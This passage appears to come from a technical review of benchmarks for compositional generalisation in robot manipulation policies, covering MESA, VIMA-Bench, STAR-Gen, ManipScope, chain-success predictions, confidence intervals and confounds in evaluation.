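| ATOM-Bench | Physical skill, conditions in the instruction | None of the 12 tested | Yes | Success, progress | About 120, inferred from the percentages |
| MESA | Subtasks, objects | None of the 20 tested | No | Success, language following | 1,000 |
| ManipScope | Objects, positions, descriptions, order of actions | None of the 48 tested | Yes | Success, response to changed instructions | 4,800 |

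The shares in the third column don't rank the suites by difficulty. CompoSuite's share is calculated over a complete grid, while RoboCombine, MESA and ManipScope use a few test tasks picked from a much larger set of possible ones. A tiny share can also go with a high score. SHARSA, for example, solved the 4 × 5 puzzle in 95% of its attempts.

Only four suites report how well a policy performs the parts by themselves. The others compare unseen compositions with whole training tasks, which can mislead if one set of tasks is easier. In MESA, π0.5 scored 62.8% on the training tasks and 46.7% on unseen compositions. Recombination may not account for all of that 16-point gap, because the unseen compositions have no matching training tasks and some are longer. π0.5 scored higher, at 68.6%, when the target objects started on the half of the table where the training data never put them. Policies generally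 did worse with new positions when Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, so the ten tasks in that test are probably easier.

MESA also measures whether the robot did the wrong task, using the score L = S/(S + D), where S is the success rate and D is the share of attempts in which the robot completed some other feasible task. π0.5's L was 87.6% on the training tasks and 81.5% on unseen compositions, which implies that D rose only from about 9% to 11%. So in most of the extra failures, the robot completed no feasible task.

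### Levels of novelty

Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *VIMA*, separated several kinds of novelty in an early benchmark, VIMA-Bench. Its instructions mix words and pictures, for example "put" followed by a picture of an object and a picture of a container. Policies learn by BC from 650,000 scripted demonstrations of 13 tasks and then face four levels of test:

1. The training instructions, with the objects in new places.
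2. New combinations of familiar objects and textures.
3. Objects and textures that are absent from training.
4. Four new kinds of task.

Only level 2 of VIMA-Bench tests unseen compositions. Jiang and colleagues found that their own policy did almost as well on levels 2 and 3 as on level 1, while other designs lost up to 20%. Every policy did much worse on level 4. The good result on level 2 may not carry over to vision-language-action models (VLAs). VIMA-Bench's actions are whole movements, such as picking an object up at one position and placing it at another, so a new texture on a familiar object hardly changes what the policy has to do.

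Each level is described as strictly harder than the one before. MESA suggests that the order of difficulty depends on how new the objects are. π0.5 scored 55.4% with new objects of familiar types, 46.7% on new compositions and 26.4% with new types of object.

ClevrSkills, a benchmark that Haresh, Dijkman and colleagues published in 2024, sorts tasks into three levels by how much composition they require, from basic motor skills to tasks that combine them. RoboHiMan's four levels instead change the training data and keep the test tasks the same.

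The STAR-Gen taxonomy of Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classifies changes to a task by what they affect. A visual change alters the camera images, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change alters the actions that a good policy would take. Moving a carrot is both visual and behavioural, while making it heavier without changing its appearance is only behavioural. The three types and their combinations give seven categories, which the taxonomy divides into 22 axes.

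The taxonomy was tested on three vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 885 physical trials, with five trials per model on each of four base tasks and 55 changed versions. The policies generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new movements, except when the camera moved. The average correlation between axes was 0.84 within the visual category but 0.02 across categories, so results in one category were a poor guide to results in another. The average was −0.07 within the semantic category, which suggests that understanding a rephrased instruction and identifying an object by its colour are separate abilities. These correlations were calculated from only a few policies.

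STAR-Gen deliberately covers one change at a time. For example, it excludes a change from "pick up the plate" to "push the cup", which alters both the verb and the object. An unseen composition combines two or more changes that the training data covers separately, so it falls outside the taxonomy. But single-change tests can still show whether a policy handles each part before anyone tests the combination.

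### ManipScope

ManipScope, released in November 2026, combines graded tasks with tests for why a policy fails. Li and colleagues built 48 scenes from the objects and skills in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks. ManipScope links each scene to the training tasks it draws on (34 of the 50 across all scenes) and provides no demonstrations for the scenes themselves. Li and colleagues ran 12 published policies, all trained on RoboTwin, 100 times on each scene.

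The table gives success rates in per cent for the policy with the highest overall score, G0.5, and two others.

| Family | Example | Scenes | G0.5 | π0.5 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with a changed object | Put a tea box on a scale | 10 | 58 | 46 | 51 |
| Skill with a changed position | Put a card to the right of a scanner | 9 | 44 | 24 | 40 |
| Object identified by a property | Pick up the red block out of three | 9 | 67 | 48 | 57 |
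| Object identified by a description | Pick up the block that is on the plate | 7 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| Skills in sequence | Put a tea box in a basket, then ring a bell | 6 | 35 | 32 | 41 |
| Mixtures | The same sequence, with a second object to confuse it | 7 | 23 | 20 | 8 |

With the six families weighted equally, G0.5 averaged 40.4%, Motus 35.0% and π0.5 31.4%. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that moved the arms through tool calls, scored 76.4%, but it had five attempts per scene, received contact feedback and took about 12 minutes per attempt. The comparison therefore shows that the scenes can be solved. It doesn't show that one kind of architecture is better.

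ManipScope also has three difficulty levels: nine scenes that change one thing, 29 that add a distinction or a second action, and ten that combine several constraints. Every policy's success rate fell with each level, and G0.5's went from 61% to 44% to 22%. The team assigned the levels by judgement, and some scenes may be harder simply because the object is awkward to grasp.

In 9,587 failed attempts across 11 scenes where the robot had to pick one object out of several, it moved a wrong object by at least five centimetres in 84.6% of attempts, only the right one in 3.0%, and nothing in 12.4%. Because the robot could have moved objects by accident, a rerun of 2,400 attempts recorded the grippers. The robot had grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failed attempts and 5.8% of the successful ones.

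When the instruction named each object in turn, the policies followed every instruction on only 3.9% of starting states, compared with 16% expected by chance. A robot that ignores the instruction and picks one of k objects at random each time will follow all k instructions with probability 1/kᵏ, which is 25% for two objects, 3.7% for three, and 16% on average over the ten scenes in the test. The policies did worse because they strongly preferred certain objects. On 68% of starting states, they moved the same object first whatever the instruction, so they could follow at most one of the instructions.

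These preferences make raw success rates a misleading measure of how well the policies understood the request. Across all 12 policies, success was 77.0% in a scene where the target was the smaller of two blocks, which the policies prefer anyway, and 1.2% in a scene where the target was the block on the plate.

The preferences probably come from the demonstrations. When told to pick up the blue block on two unmodified training tasks, five of the six policies whose published scores the team could reproduce never moved it first. They moved the red block first in 99 of 100 runs, and the scripted demonstrations always start with the red block. In another training task, the demonstrations start with the smallest block, and the team predicted that the policies would too. When told to pick up the largest block, eight policies moved the smallest one first in 145 of 160 runs. The demonstrations don't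 force this behaviour, though, because LingBot-VA and π0.5 reportedly learned from the same ones as most of the other policies, yet LingBot-VA followed all three colour instructions on all ten starting states and π0.5 did so on six.

The team tried two remedies on one policy, DM0.5, which had failed to follow at least one instruction on every starting state. The first remedy exaggerated the instruction's effect on the policy's actions, much like the counterfactual guidance tested on LIBERO. DM0.5 still did not follow every instruction on any state. In the second, a GPT-6 agent moved the open gripper to the right object before DM0.5 took over. DM0.5 then followed every instruction on seven of ten states in one scene, six of ten in another and three of ten in a third. Success in the three-colour scene rose from 12 to 27 of 30 attempts, so DM0.5 could handle the blocks well once the agent had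 chosen the target.

ManipScope's results come entirely from simulation, and some of its success checks are lenient. In one bottle scene, an attempt counts as a success even if the robot also moves the wrong bottle, and a stricter rule would lower the average score from 47.8% to 37.9%.

### What the parts predict for a chain

Suppose a policy puts a cup on a coaster in 80% of attempts and turns a switch in 70%. If the two outcomes are independent, it should do both in sequence in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of attempts. Ten successes in 20 attempts at the sequence would be little evidence that composition has failed, since about 11 are expected. One success in 20 would be strong evidence, because a policy with a true rate of 56% would do that badly in only about two of every million sets of 20 attempts.

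The skills may not be independent, since an awkward arrangement of objects could make both fail. But if they work as well in the chain as they do alone, the first fails in 20% of attempts and the second in 30%, so the chain must succeed between 50% and 70% of the time, however the failures overlap. A score of 5% is possible only if at least one skill does worse in the chain. For the same reason, the failures Motus's skills show when run separately can't explain its 20% on RoboCombine, where their separate success rates implied about 77%.

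The predicted success rate falls quickly as chains get longer. If nine independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 39% of the time, so a low score on RoboHiMan's longest tasks isn't necessarily a composition failure.

Other scores need the same comparison. In the example with 50% success on the chain, the two skills average 75% individually, so the generalisation gap is 25 points even though the policy chains them about as well as could be expected. Ordered success is 50%, and transition conversion is 50/80, or 63%, which is close to the second skill's own success rate of 70%.

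The "nearly all held-out tasks" result on CompoSuite counts a task if the policy succeeds at least once. This measure can show that a policy is able to complete a task, but it gives almost no indication of how reliably the policy does so.

Measures of partial progress can also obscure large differences in success rate. On unseen compositions in the two-arm benchmark of Zhang, Ran and colleagues, the combined network succeeded about four times as often as the two separate policies, but it completed 44% of the required steps and they completed 41%.

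*One Word, Different Action* (2026) uses a stricter measure on a physical robot. Each task that combines several constraints has matching tasks with one constraint each, in the same physical setup. The combined task counts only if the robot has solved all the matching ones. This avoids counting a failure on a single constraint as a composition failure, but it leaves fewer cases to score. If the robot solves two matching tasks 80% and 70% of the time, and the successes are independent, 56% of the cases remain.

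### How many attempts a ranking needs

A policy that succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts has a measured rate of 20%, but its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For k successes in n attempts, its 95% limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

with z = 1.96. For 4 of 20, this gives about 8% to 42%. For Motus's 19.7% on RoboCombine, or 75 of 380, it gives 16% to 24%. The formula also works when a policy never succeeds, which is common in these benchmarks. After 0 of 20, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

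Twenty attempts per method are enough to tell 20% from 60% about four times in five. Telling 20% from 30% equally reliably takes about 290 attempts per method. Several published comparisons are too small to rank the methods:

| Comparison | Results | Attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCombine, Motus with and without correct timing | 19.7% and 17.4% | 380 |
| RoboCombine on a physical robot, with and without PRTI | Progress of 0.80 and 0.75 | 65 |
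| CompoSuite, modular BC and modular IQL on unseen expert tasks | 88% and 86% | 96 |
| ATOM-Bench, π0.5 and Motus on single-arm compositions | 16% and 11% | About 120 |
| Staircase and L patterns in other kitchens | 31 and 24 successes | 40 |
| ManipScope, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 185 and 183 successes | 240 |

Results on individual tasks are usually even less conclusive. *RoboCoach* (2026), a method that trains separate skill policies and joins them, succeeded in 13, 3, 5 and 7 of 20 physical attempts on each of four unseen sequences, while a single VLA never succeeded. The total of 28 successes to 0 is decisive, but the result of 3 to 0 on one sequence is not, because two equally good methods would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time. ManipScope's agents had only five attempts per scene, and one success in five is compatible with any true success rate from 4%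 to 62%.

Even a large total can depend on a few tasks. In the RoboCombine results of Zhang and colleagues, 15 of FastWAM's 23 successes with correct order and timing came from one of the 19 sequences, and 8 of LingBot-VLA's 12 came from another. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends heavily on which sequences the designers included. Motus's scores on individual sequences range from 0% to 75%. Treating the 19 sequences as a sample of all those the designers could have chosen widens the interval for Motus to about 10% to 29%.

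MESA and ManipScope test every policy from the same starting states, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. Some teams, such as Yang and colleagues, trained each policy only once.

### Other reasons for a low score

A test of an unseen composition often changes something besides the combination, and that other change may cause the failure. Each of the common confounds has a control.

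| What else changed | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Compare with training tasks of the same length, or with the product of the steps' success rates | Some tests in the two-arm benchmark keep the same skills and change only their order |
| New wording | Give the instruction in the form used in training | RoboCombine can give the policy the familiar instruction for one skill at a time |
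| New appearance | Repeat the test in an unmodified training scene | ManipScope asked for the blue block in the original training tasks |
| A weak component skill | Test each part alone in the same simulator | ManipScope ran the training tasks linked to its scenes |

The wording of an instruction can affect a policy's score. X-VLA, one of the policies in ManipScope, expects a task name rather than a sentence. On one training task, it succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts when given the name and 9 of 30 when given an ordinary instruction. Its low scores on new scenes therefore may not reflect difficulty with new combinations, and Li and colleagues excluded it from their conclusions about instruction following.

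They also excluded π0, because the version they tested succeeded in only 2 of 140 attempts at the linked training tasks. To check whether weak skills could explain the 3.9% score for the other ten policies, they dropped the six pairs of policy and scene in which the policy had scored below 30% on a linked training task. The score on the remaining pairs was 3.1%, so weak skills weren't the main cause.

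Chaining separately recorded skills almost always produces unfamiliar handoff states, so these states are part of what a chaining test should measure and don't belong in the table. The sequence tests also lack some controls. RoboCombine tests the skills separately but doesn't repeat those separate tests in its new scenes, and ManipScope has no training tasks matched in length to its two-step scenes.
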